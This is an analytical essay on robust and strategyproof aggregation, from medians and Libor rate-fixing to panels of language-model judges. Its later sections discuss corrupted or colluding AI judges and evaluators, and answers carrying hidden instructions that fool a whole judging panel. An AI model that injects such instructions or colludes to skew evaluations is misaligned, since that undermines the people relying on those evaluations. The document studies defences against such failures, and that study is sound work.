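Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules of this kind that treat members alike and never return a result when another would suit everyone better. Each rule takes the median of the members' reports and a set of fixed values, one fewer than the number of members. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) call these values phantom voters in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. With three judges, phantoms at 0 and 10 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Two phantoms at 0 give the lowest of the judges' scores, and two at 5 keep the result at 5 unless all three judges score above 5 or all three score below it.

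Adding a phantom, which is one fixed vote, also removes an incentive to misreport on even-sized panels. Without it, if four judges want 4, 6, 7 and 9, the usual median is 6.5, the midpoint of 6 and 7, so the judge who wants 7 can get exactly 7 by reporting 8.

The trimmed mean isn't strategyproof, because it averages several scores. If five judges want 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, dropping the 4 and the 9 and averaging the rest gives 7. The judge who wants 8 can raise this to 7.33 by reporting 10, because the 9 then counts instead of the 8.

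### Where the median's protection ends

The median also resists manipulation by groups, as long as each member cares only about this one result. To raise it, someone who wanted the current result or a lower one must report a higher value, which leaves that person worse off. This protection fails if the person gets something in return, such as a bribe or a favour in another contest. For example, in the original panel of nine, three judges who want a 7 can raise the median to 8 by reporting 10.

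Strategyproofness also doesn't help if members want something other than an accurate result. A judge who wants the highest possible result prefers a 10, so reporting 10 counts as truthful under the definition, even if the judge thinks the answer deserves a 6. The median then limits the damage only through rank counting, as it does for any corrupted scores.

With several criteria, the coordinate-wise median is still strategyproof for a single member who wants to minimise the Euclidean distance to their preferred result, because each coordinate is a separate vote. But groups can now gain by misreporting together. Suppose three judges want (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). If they report honestly, the median is (0, 0, 0), which is 10 away from what each of them wants. If they all report (3.33, 3.33, 3.33) instead, the distance falls to 8.16 for each of them.

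### How far can one member manipulate the geometric median?

The geometric median gives those three judges the better result without any collusion, but a single member can manipulate it. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three members, to which we add numbers. One member wants (0, 0), another wants (0, 6), and the third wants a point very far to the right. Each member pulls the geometric median toward its reported point with equal strength, and the third member's pull is effectively horizontal. Three equal pulls balance only when they are 120 degrees apart, which puts the geometric median at (1.73, 3), a distance of 3.46 from the second member's preferred point. If that member reports (0, 9) instead, the geometric median moves to (2.60, 4.5), which is 3 from the point the member actually wants.

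Honest reporting therefore leaves the result about 15% further away than the member could get it by misreporting. On a scale from 0 to 10, with the third member at (10, 3), the second member can only reduce the distance from 3.46 to 3.40.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in general, this ratio has no upper limit. In their worst case, the other members' points lie close to a line, so one member can shift the geometric median much more easily along the line than across it. That member does best by reporting a point closer to the line than their true preference. Large gains require a preferred point in a very specific position, so strong incentives should be rare in practice. But if many members move their reports towards the line, the points lie even closer to it and the incentive grows.

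For large panels there is an approximate guarantee. It assumes that the other members' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. As the panel grows, the ratio is then very likely to be at most 1 + SKEW(H), plus a margin that shrinks to zero, where

SKEW(H) = max over directions u of length 1 of ‖Hu‖ / (u·Hu) − 1.

The matrix H describes how sharply the average distance to the reports curves around the geometric median. If it curves equally in all directions, SKEW(H) is 0 and a member gains almost nothing by misreporting. If the sharpest curvature is four times the weakest, the paper's bounds put SKEW(H) between 25% and 300%. The theorem doesn't specify how large the panel must be for the guarantee to hold, and it covers one strategic member rather than a group.

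### Banks that set their own reference rate

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a reference interest rate for loans and derivatives. Together with related rates, it affected contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes how it worked. Each business day, the 6 to 18 banks on each currency's panel reported the rates at which they could borrow from other banks. The calculation agent dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the rates and averaged the rest.

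Banks had two reasons to misreport. Reporting a low rate made a bank look healthy during the financial crisis, and a small shift in Libor could make its trades more profitable. Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million for every hundredth of a percentage point that rates moved. In 2012 a US regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting from as early as 2005, and UBS settled for $1.5 billion. Pascall's *Tail Wagging the Dog* reports that the European Commission settled with eight institutions for €1.7 billion in 2013.

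A single bank can still move a trimmed average. On 29 June 2012, seven banks reported rates for the Australian dollar, and the rule dropped the highest and the lowest. If the bank with the lowest rate had instead matched the highest, the rule would have dropped the second-lowest rate, 3.99%, and included a rate of 4.03% in its place, raising the average of the five remaining rates by 0.8 basis points.

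Eisl and colleagues repeated this calculation for almost every business day from January 2005 to June 2012. On average, one bank could have moved the three-month rate by 1.13 basis points for the Australian dollar, which had a panel of seven or eight banks, and by 0.45 for the US dollar, which had 16 to 18. It could have moved Euribor, a similar euro rate with around 40 banks and less trimming, by 0.17. A move of 0.45 basis points would be worth about €31 million to a bank with a position like Deutsche Bank's.

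The next table shows the average effect of several banks acting together, in basis points:

| Banks that misreport | US dollar Libor, trimmed mean | US dollar Libor, median | Euribor, trimmed mean | Euribor, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Three | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Choosing one of the rates left after trimming at random, instead of averaging them, had about the same average effect as the trimmed mean but made the outcome less predictable. The median did better except when three banks colluded on the small Australian dollar panel, where it did worst and the plain average did best. We can see why with seven evenly spaced rates. Raising the lowest three to match the highest shifts the median by half the range of the rates, the trimmed mean by 40% of it and the average by 36%.

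Shaded inputs can also move the result further when the honest inputs are more spread out. For the US dollar, the effect of three banks rose from 0.16 basis points before July 2007 to 2.15 afterwards, when the crisis drove the banks' rates apart.

These figures measure only what banks could have done. Banks' positions in the ranking changed so much from day to day that a specific manipulation was very hard to detect from the rates alone, and investigators relied on emails and phone calls. *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (University of Amsterdam, 2017) describes research showing that larger groups, whole subsets of the major banks, could have colluded, and that the rates remained vulnerable after reforms.

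### Figure skating before and after 2002

Figure skating used to rank skaters by majority among the judges, which gave a lone biased judge little influence. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares skating's judging unfavourably with ski jumping's. Zitzewitz found that judges in both sports favoured their compatriots. In ski jumping, the other judges compensated for this bias, while skating judges appeared to trade votes and form blocs.

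The way the sports chose their judges may have contributed. Biased judges were less likely to be picked for the Olympics in ski jumping, which selected judges centrally, and more likely in skating, where national federations chose them. Zitzewitz also found that both sports, and skating in particular, discounted extreme marks too heavily. This may have encouraged vote trading, because a judge's high mark had little effect unless other judges also gave high marks.

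After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, skating adopted a points system that drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. It also hid which judge had given which mark, so that judges couldn't check whether others had voted as agreed. But Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was slightly larger after the reforms. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trimming, since anonymity also made it harder for outsiders to spot biased judges.

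### Labellers who want to influence a model

People who label training data can have a stake in the result too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers choose the better of two outputs, and training uses their choices to shape a model's behaviour. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each want the model to suit their own preferences.

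In this model, each output has d known features and each labeller has d weights. An output's reward for a labeller is the weighted sum of its features, and the aim is to maximise the average reward across labellers. Suppose two labellers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model can produce an output with features (0.5, 0.5) or (0.75, 0). The first output has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. But if the first labeller answers as if their weights were (1, −1), the first output's apparent total falls to 0.5. The method then chooses the second output, which raises the first labeller's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

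One labeller can do much more harm by pretending to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. If a nearly worthless output has a lot of that feature, an existing method that maximises average reward will choose it.

Any strategyproof method, meaning one that rules out all such incentives, can end up with as little as 1/n of the best possible average reward when there are n labellers, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. By this theorem, if voters can have any preferences, a strategyproof rule without random choices must either always follow one voter or only choose between two options. A method that always follows one of nine labellers may pick an output that is worthless to the other eight, even when another output would suit all nine almost perfectly.

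Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their choices, with a margin of error.
2. Find every coordinate-wise median that is possible within those margins.
3. Choose the behaviour whose reward is highest in the worst of these cases.

The method avoids the 1/n limit by assuming that the model can set the average level of each feature independently, within a fixed range. The model then does best by setting a feature to its highest level if the median weight is positive and to its lowest if it is negative. Each labeller in effect votes for or against each feature, so a false vote can only help the side they oppose. The assumption fails when features conflict, for example if a reply can't be both short and detailed.

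Labellers still have some incentive to misreport because the estimated weights contain errors. If each labeller makes N comparisons, a labeller can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/N) by misreporting, ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ is larger when the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. The comparisons have to cover all of those behaviours, not just the best one, because a false report could lead to any of them.

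Using the median also costs accuracy. The bound on the loss in average reward is of order

√(d/n) + nκ*√(d/N),

where κ* measures coverage of the best behaviour only. To keep the second term constant, N must grow with n², so nine labellers would each need 81 times as many comparisons as a single labeller.

The first term accounts for the difference between the median and the average of the labellers' weights. According to the proof, this difference shrinks as labellers are added, for any light-tailed distribution of weights, but this is false for skewed distributions. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −3. With many labellers, the median is 1 and the average is close to −0.6, so the method raises the feature although lowering it would give a higher average reward. The median does not reflect how strongly the minority objects, but a rule that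 did would give labellers a reason to exaggerate.

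## When does a panel of AI judges fit these models?

In a panel of language models, several models read the same answer, each returns a score or a verdict, and an aggregation rule combines the results. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed this as an alternative to a single judge, which at the time was usually GPT-4. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three smaller models from different developers.

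For factual questions, each judge compared an answer with a reference and called it correct or incorrect, and the panel took the most common verdict. For chatbot answers, the judges gave scores from 1 to 5. Three judges often produced no clear majority, so the panel averaged their scores. A median would also have solved this. For example, the median of 2, 3 and 5 is 3.

On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 and cost seven to eight times as much as the panel. But GPT-4's agreement on the first set rose to 0.73 when the prompt told it not to overthink, and Haiku alone slightly beat the panel on the third set.

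Verga and colleagues chose judges from different developers because models tend to favour their own outputs. As a judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, while human voters had ranked it fourth. These models are now long out of date. The tests included no deliberately corrupted judges, so they measured accuracy rather than robustness.

### What is an input, and what is the true score?

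Acharya and colleagues define a judge as a language model, a rubric that sets the criteria and scale, and a parser program that extracts scores from the model's text. An input is whatever the parser returns for one judge and one answer. If the text is malformed, the parser may return zero for every criterion, so a careful judgement with a missing bracket can become a corrupted input.

The true score is harder to define. Acharya and colleagues assume that every answer has a true score nobody can observe, and that each honest judge is right on average. In their tests, labels from human annotators or from GPT-4 stand in for the truth, depending on the dataset. The second assumption fails if honest judges share a bias, like the earlier panel that added a point for length. It also fails at the ends of the scale if an honest judge's scores vary. When an answer is worth 10 out of 10, the judge can't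 score it too high, so any errors pull its average below 10.

Without any labels, even the ranking of two models can be impossible to recover. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that under mild assumptions pass/fail verdicts from a weak judge are enough to rank models correctly, but scores with three or more levels are not. Pass/fail verdicts are enough because a judge who passes good answers more often than bad ones, and treats both models alike, will pass more answers from the better model.

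With three score levels, 0, 1 and 2, suppose a judge gives half of model A's answers a 0 and half a 1, and gives 60% of model B's answers a 0 and 40% a 2. If the judge is accurate, B is better, with a mean of 0.8 against A's 0.5. But if the judge marks half of all answers worth 1 down to 0, A's answers could all be worth 1, and A would be better, with a mean of 1 against B's 0.8. The published version, *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026), notes that the usual practice allows for sampling error but ignores uncertainty about how good the judges are.

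### Is the judge, the score or the answer corrupted?

Suppose five judges score 1,000 answers, and 1,000 of the 5,000 scores are corrupted. The corrupted fraction is 20%, but the harm depends on where the corrupted scores fall:

| Where the corruption lies | Answers for which most scores are corrupted |
|---|---|
| One judge is always corrupted | 0 |
| Each score has a 20% chance of corruption | About 58 |
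| All five scores are corrupted for 200 answers | 200 |

If one judge is always corrupted, its record on other answers can help identify it, much as momentum exposes a machine that always errs in the same direction. If hidden instructions in an answer fool every judge, all the scores for that answer are corrupted, and no aggregation rule can recover an honest one.

Acharya and colleagues use the second model. Each judge i has its own failure rate α_i, and a separate random draw decides whether its score for each answer is corrupted. This suits parser failures, which happen only on some answers. On one benchmark, the average judge failed on 3.4% of answers and the smallest judge failed on 33%. But their main theorem assumes that judges fail independently, which rules out answers that make the whole panel fail.

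### Scores, votes, rankings and text

The kind of output determines which of the earlier rules can be used:

| Output | Counterpart of the average | Robust counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One score | Average score | Median or trimmed mean |
| Scores on several criteria | Average of each criterion | Coordinate-wise or geometric median |
| Yes or no | Share of yes votes | Majority vote |
| Comparisons of two answers | Average probability that one is better | Majority vote on each pair |
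| Free text | None | The most common answer, or the most typical text |

Most of the theory applies to single scores, but small panels leave few choices of estimator. With three judges, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores is the median.

A majority vote is the median of zeros and ones. Acharya and colleagues give its limit as the usual one, a corrupted fraction below 1/2, but that is enough only if the honest judges agree. If honest judges are right with probability a and corrupted ones always vote wrongly, the majority of a large panel is right only when

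α < 1 − 1/(2a).

This limit is 29% when honest judges are right 70% of the time, and 17% when they are right 60% of the time. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models were worth only about two independent voters.

Other thresholds protect better against one kind of error but worse against the other. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a panel accepts a generated database query only if every judge approves it. One corrupted judge can block any query, but cannot get a bad one accepted unless all the others also approve it.

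*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a milder veto for judges that approve too readily. The panel rejects an output if at least 4 of 14 judges call it invalid. The largest error was 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for majority voting, which was sensitive to the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or malformed. Four corrupted judges can reject any output, but it takes 11 to approve one that every honest judge rejects.

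For rankings, judges often compare answers in pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a strength s and sets the probability that answer i beats answer j to

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, show that fitting this model to all the judges' stated probabilities is equivalent to fitting it to the average probability for each pair. One overconfident judge can therefore decide the result. If two judges give A a 60% chance of being better than B and a third gives it 1%, the average is about 40% and B wins. If each judge casts a vote instead, A wins two to one.

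Qian and colleagues' own method divides s_i − s_j by a noise level that it estimates for each judge without human labels. It is meant for judges that differ in consistency and doesn't solve this problem. Its best fit to the three probabilities above treats the two cautious judges as pure noise and follows the confident one.

Majority votes on pairs of answers can also contradict each other. If three judges rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One counterpart of the median is the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges, but three rankings tie in this example.

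Free text can't be averaged, but if the answers are short, such as a number or a name, the panel can extract them and choose the most common one. For longer text, it can choose the output with the smallest total distance to the others, but the distance must reflect meaning. "The proof is valid" and "the proof is not valid" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings. If the judges discuss their answers first, as in a debate, their outputs are no longer independent, and Acharya and colleagues say their analysis does not directly apply.

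### RoPoLL's case against averaging

RoPoLL, a method by Acharya and colleagues, takes the geometric median of the panel's scores instead of their average. They model judge failures as Huber contamination, in which judge i fails at rate α_i. The corrupted scores can come from a parser that returns zeros, a judge that always gives full marks, or a judge that confuses the criteria.

If y is the true score and q_i is the mean of judge i's corrupted scores, the expected value of the panel's average is

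y + (1/n) Σ α_i (q_i − y).

The proof that the bias has no upper limit places one judge's q_i at a distance of nB/α_i from y. The bias is then B, which can be any number. A larger panel doesn't help because the corrupted score moves further away as n grows.

This argument applies only when scores can fall outside the scale. If one of three judges fails 10% of the time, its corrupted scores must be 30 points from the truth to bias the average by one point. Parsers do occasionally return out-of-range scores, and Acharya and colleagues' data contain a few, but a simple check can reject them or clip them to the nearest end of the scale. The bias for each criterion is then at most αK on a scale from 0 to K, where α is the average failure rate, by the earlier limit for bounded scores. The same check would have removed most of the average's disadvantage in Acharya and colleagues' heavy-tailed tests,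 where the average's error was up to about 540 times that of the geometric median.

Averaging can still be a poor choice, because the limit of αK applies to the mean error over many random failures, and the error for a single answer can be much larger. If two judges give a 7 and a parser failure turns the third score into a 0, the average is 4.67 and the median is 7. A robust rule is clearly better when honest scores are close together and failures lie far from them.

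The case for using the geometric median rather than the coordinate-wise median is weaker. Acharya and colleagues give an example, illustrated with three good judges and one bad one, in which two criteria are each scored from 0 to 5. The true score is (2.5, 2.5), and the bad judge gives (0, 5). They argue that a coordinate-wise median detects nothing unusual, because 0 and 5 are both allowed scores, whereas the geometric median gives the distant point less weight.

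But the coordinate-wise median doesn't need to notice anything unusual, because it depends only on ranks. Suppose the good judges give (2.4, 2.6), (2.5, 2.4) and (2.6, 2.5):

| Rule | Result | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.88, 3.13) | 0.88 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.45, 2.55) | 0.07 |
| Geometric median | (2.4, 2.6) | 0.14 |

Both medians stay near the correct scores despite the bad judges, and the coordinate-wise median is closer. But if the good judges give (2.4, 2.4), (2.5, 2.5) and (2.6, 2.6) instead, the geometric median is exactly right and the coordinate-wise median is off by 0.07. The example therefore doesn't show that either median is better in general.

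### What the bounds guarantee

Acharya and colleagues' upper bound combines Minsker's lemma with a limit on how far honest scores are likely to be from the truth. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nβ²/2), the error of the geometric median is at most

[(1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β)] · σ( 3.6√d + √(8 log(2(1 − α)/β)) ),

where β is a safety margin between 0 and 1/2 − α. The number of judges, n, appears only in the probability. Adding judges makes the bound more likely to hold, but doesn't make it smaller.

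The lower bound for any rule is of order σ(√(d/n) + α/(1 − α)). Acharya and colleagues claim in the abstract that the upper and lower bounds match on the random error, σ√(d/n), and in the conference listing that the method converges at that rate. Neither claim follows from the stated upper bound. In an appendix to the longer version, they call an earlier theorem with this rate incorrect.

A better proof could not restore the rate without a further assumption, such as symmetry, because the theorem allows skewed honest scores. The earlier panel's scores, for example, had a mean of 6.2 and a median of 8. With a single criterion, the geometric median of such scores converges to 8 rather than to the mean of 6.2, even if no judge is corrupted. For symmetric Gaussian noise, the paper's simulations show the error falling as judges are added, towards a floor of about σα√d/(1 − α).

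The appendix also corrects the ratio between the two floors, which is of order √d/α, not √d as in the abstract. For five criteria and α = 10%, the ratio is about 22 instead of 2.2, ignoring constants.

With α = 10% and the suggested margin of β = 0.2, the theorem requires 150 judges to guarantee its bound with 95% probability. With three judges, the guaranteed probability is 6%. For five criteria, the bound is about 13.5σ. On a scale from 0 to 4, no two sets of five scores are more than 8.9 apart, so the bound is uninformative unless σ is below 0.66.

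A second version of the theorem allows judges' failures to be correlated. It holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(β²n_e), where n_e is the effective panel size. Since β is below 1/2, this bound is zero or negative unless n_e exceeds 4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a panel of three. Acharya and colleagues concede that it gives no useful probability for their own panels, but suggest that it would for an effective size of up to 7 and a margin of β = 0.2. At that margin, the bound is positive only if the effective size exceeds 25.

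Minsker's lemma on its own is more useful for small panels, because it doesn't involve probability. If two of three judges' scores are within r of the true score, the geometric median is within 1.15r of it, wherever the third score lies. But if two of the three scores are corrupted, the lemma no longer bounds the error. When each score independently has a 30% chance of corruption, this happens for about 22% of answers, even though the average corrupted fraction is well below one half.

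### Choosing blocks for a panel

Median-of-means is of little use for a panel of three to five judges. With three judges, the only option besides the average and the median is to use two blocks. The result is the midpoint between one judge's score and the average of the other two, which a single corrupted score can move as far as the scale allows. With five judges in blocks of two, two and one, two corrupted judges can spoil two of the three blocks, whereas the plain median withstands any two. Acharya and colleagues reject the method at this size for similar reasons. The standard guarantee also needs 24 blocks for a 5% failure probability.

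It can help when we want to estimate a model's average score over many answers. Suppose again that five judges score 1,000 answers, and one faulty judge gives every answer a 10. If we divide the 5,000 scores into blocks at random, about a fifth of the scores in each block come from the faulty judge, so almost every block is spoiled. If we instead put each judge's scores in their own block, four of the five blocks are clean.

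The table compares this design with three others. In the first case, every honest score is 6. In the second, each honest score is an independent draw from the earlier skewed distribution of 60% 8s, 20% 6s and 20% 1s.

| Method | Honest scores all 6, true mean 6 | Skewed honest scores, true mean 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average all 5,000 scores | 6.8 | 6.96 |
| Median-of-means with 100 random blocks of 50 | 6.8 | About 7.0 |
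| Take the median for each answer, then average | 6 | 7.51 |
| Average each judge's scores, then take the median | 6 | 6.23 |

In the skewed case, taking the median for each answer is worse than plain averaging, because it discards honest low scores on each of the 1,000 answers. Averaging each judge's scores first removes the skew, and taking the median of those averages then removes the faulty judge.

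This design estimates only the overall average, not the score of any one answer. It also depends on faults staying with particular judges. If the corrupted 10s are scattered evenly across all five judges, every block average rises to about 6.96, and so does their median. Scoring more answers doesn't remove permanent differences in leniency either. If the honest judges' averages are 5.7, 5.9, 6.1 and 6.3, the faulty judge moves the result from 6 to 6.1.

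The same reasoning applies to repeated samples. Suppose five models each score one answer 20 times, and one of the models is faulty. If we group the scores at random into blocks of ten, only about one block in ten will contain no scores from the faulty model. If each model's scores form one block, four of the five blocks are again clean.

Blocks can also group judges that are likely to fail together, such as models from the same developer. Suppose nine judges come from five developers, which supply three, two, two, one and one. If the first two developers' models all give a 10, five of the nine scores are corrupted and the plain median is 10. If the third developer's models give 7 and 6, the fourth's gives 7 and the fifth's gives 8, the block averages are 10, 10, 6.5, 7 and 8. Their median is 8, which is within the range of the honest scores. But if three corrupted judges come from three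 different developers, they corrupt three of the five block averages and can push the median of those averages outside the honest range, while the plain median of all nine scores would stay within it.

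## What have tests on panels of language models found?

Most tests of robust rules on panels of language models simulate the corruption. Researchers replace some scores or make some models misbehave, then compare the panel's result with a reference answer. These tests show how a rule responds to one kind of corruption, but not how often that kind occurs.

Acharya and colleagues also measured one natural kind of failure. They collected scores from 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. The models scored answers from three benchmarks with a shared rubric:

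| Benchmark | Answers | Scores | Source of the reference scores | Parser failures: average judge, worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer 2 | 1,000 | Five criteria, 0 to 4 | Trained human annotators | 0.6%, 2.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 1,000 | Four criteria, 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | None |
| HelpSteer 3 | 2,017 or 100 | One preference between two answers, −4 to 4 | Human preferences | 3.4%, 33% |

The paper gives two sizes for the HelpSteer 3 sample, and the released data contain 100 items.

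### How often judges fail on their own

If three judges independently fail to return readable scores, each on 3.4% of answers, at least one fails on about 10% of answers, but two or more fail on only 0.3%. If each judge fails on 0.6% of answers, these figures are 1.8% and 0.01%.

Gemma-4B, the smallest judge, failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 items. But large models can fail often too. Three Claude models scored only this benchmark, and including them raises the average failure rate from 3.4% to 6.0%. If both averages were calculated the same way, the Claude models failed on about 17% of items. Parser failures may reflect whether a model keeps to the required format more than how well it judges.

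These failures are also easy to deal with, because the program can detect them and then ignore the judge for that answer or ask it again. Acharya and colleagues left out the failed scores when they tested the rules on clean data, and overwrote them with artificial scores in the other tests, so their experiments don't show how well the rules handle natural failures. They call a large test on natural failures the most important next step.

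### Four kinds of injected corruption

The main tests used four panels of three judges, with 21 to 89 billion parameters per panel. Each judge's scores for each answer had the same chance of being replaced, from 10% to 50%. There were four kinds of replacement:

- **Zeros**, as after a parser failure.
- **Inverted scores**, which turn a true 1 into a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **Random extremes**, which set each criterion to the lowest or highest score at random.
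- **Distant outliers**, which add 10 points and heavy-tailed noise to the true score.

The error in each test is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the reference scores.

Distant outliers produced the roughly 540-fold gap mentioned earlier. On HelpSteer 2, with 40% of the scores replaced, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median an error of about 9.2. Both results are useless on a scale from 0 to 4, where always returning a 2 would have had a much smaller error. The geometric median did so badly because, at this rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupted for about 35% of answers, and the corrupted scores could fall far outside the scale. The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median in this test.

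With zeros and inverted scores, the errors of the average and the geometric median differed by at most 0.3 for the largest panel. Acharya and colleagues say this is because these kinds of corruption leave the average roughly unchanged. That can't be right for zeros, which lower the average of any panel whose honest scores are above 0.

A more likely reason is that a panel of three often loses its honest majority. If each judge fails independently 30% of the time, two or three judges are corrupted for 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of answers. When two judges give zeros, the median is zero, while the average still gives the honest judge's score a third of the weight.

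To see the effect on the error, suppose that the honest judges are exactly right and that every corrupted score is wrong by the same amount D in the same direction. If r is the corruption rate, the root mean square error is D√((r + 2r²)/3) for the average and D√(3r² − 2r³) for the median:

| Corruption rate | Answers with two or three corrupted judges | Error of the average | Error of the median |
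|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.20D | 0.17D |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.31D | 0.32D |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.40D | 0.46D |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.49D | 0.59D |
| 50% | 50% | 0.58D | 0.71D |

The median and the average have equal squared error when one score in six is corrupted. Above that rate, the average has the smaller squared error because squaring penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. But when 30% of scores are corrupted, the median is exactly right for 78% of answers and the average for only 34%, so the median is still the better choice for a user who mainly wants as many correct scores as possible.

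Real judges also make their own errors, so these figures don't predict the measured ones. The paper is unclear about which rule did better. The gap always favoured the geometric median according to one passage, but according to another it stayed within 0.3 in either direction.

### When corrupted judges disagree with each other

The geometric median had a clearer advantage when the replacement scores were random extremes. On HelpSteer 2, with 30% of the scores replaced, a panel with 38 billion parameters had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. The coordinate-wise median also did worse than the geometric median in these tests. Acharya and colleagues again say this is because it treats each criterion separately.

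The answers with two corrupted judges suggest another explanation. Suppose an honest judge correctly gives (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), while two corrupted judges give (0, 0, 0, 4, 4) and (0, 4, 4, 4, 0). The corrupted judges disagree on three criteria, which weakens their combined pull on the geometric median. On the other two criteria they agree, and there they control the coordinate-wise median completely. The table shows each rule's distance from the correct scores, and what happens if both corrupted judges give (0, 0, 0, 4, 4) instead:

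| Rule | Corrupted judges differ | Corrupted judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| Geometric median | 0.83 | 4.47 |

The geometric median's advantage in this example depends on the corrupted judges acting independently. If they coordinate, or if a shared flaw makes them fail in the same way, both medians return the corrupted scores and the average is closest to the truth.

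Acharya and colleagues also compare the 38-billion-parameter panel with Mistral-Large-3, a single 675-billion-parameter judge. With 30% of its scores replaced by random extremes, the single judge had an error of 1.55, compared with 1.18 for the panel. About a quarter of this difference doesn't depend on the robust rule, because the plain average of the panel's scores had an error of 1.45. The comparison assumes that the larger model fails as often as the smaller ones, but its natural failure rate on this benchmark was at most 2.4%.

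Without injected corruption, using the geometric median instead of the average increased the error by at most 6.4%, and by 0.9% in the median case. In a further test, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the reference scores plus unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. All three rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, presumably because the noisy copies were closer to the reference than the real judges' scores. The average was slightly more accurate than the other two. Whether the geometric median helps therefore depends on how real judges fail.

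### Evaluators that choose the best answer

Panels can also choose between answers from several models. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker models write answers and evaluator models score them. Each evaluator gives an answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest result.

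Jo and Park designed DecentLLMs as an alternative to systems in which one model, the leader, proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A leader's answer can pass even when better ones exist, and a series of corrupt leaders can delay the decision. In the main test, up to nine small open-weight models answered 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The evaluators were stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. DecentLLMs got 71% of the questions right, compared with 64% for a vote requiring a two-thirds majority and 50% for one requiring a simple majority.

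But Jo and Park didn't run the voting systems they used for comparison. They assumed that the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, which is the fourth best of nine under the two-thirds rule and the fifth best under simple majority. The results therefore show only that the evaluators' first choice is usually better than their fourth or fifth. Jo and Park also didn't compare the geometric median with a plain average of the same scores, so we can't tell whether it contributed.

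The test with corrupted evaluators used a single question. Eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, one of which came from a corrupted worker. Jo and Park then added simulated corrupted evaluators that gave the corrupted worker's answer 100 points and every other answer 0. The system chose an honest worker's answer with up to six corrupted evaluators, but the corrupted worker's answer with seven.

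Jo and Park attribute the failure to the geometric median's tolerance limit. But seven corrupted evaluators out of 15 are still a minority, so they should not have been able to move the result arbitrarily far. A better explanation is that the geometric median can be biased well before it breaks down. By Minsker's lemma, when seven of 15 inputs are corrupted, the median can be about twice as far from the truth as the honest inputs are.

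Jo and Park also published the evaluators' total scores for each answer, so we can try other rules on them. The eight honest evaluators gave the best honest answer 710 points in total and the corrupted worker's answer 181. Each corrupted evaluator gives the corrupted worker's answer 100 points and the best honest answer none, so the plain average picks the wrong answer once there are six corrupted evaluators. The geometric median fails at seven, and the median of the total scores fails at eight. The median is the simplest robust rule and does best here, though this is only one question.

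Honest evaluators also made mistakes. They ranked an incorrect answer fourth, ahead of two correct ones, and Jo and Park conclude that the evaluators' scoring needs to be more reliable. No aggregation rule can correct such errors if most evaluators prefer the same wrong answer.

### Did one honest agent outvote six malicious ones?

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of seven agents can reach the right answer even if six are malicious. This seems to contradict both the limit of one half for a trusted collector and the limit of one third for machines that exchange messages.

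Their method, which we can call confidence-weighted consensus, gives each agent's answer a confidence between 0 and 1 and has two stages:

1. Each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour whose confidence is higher than its own.
2. The group returns the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

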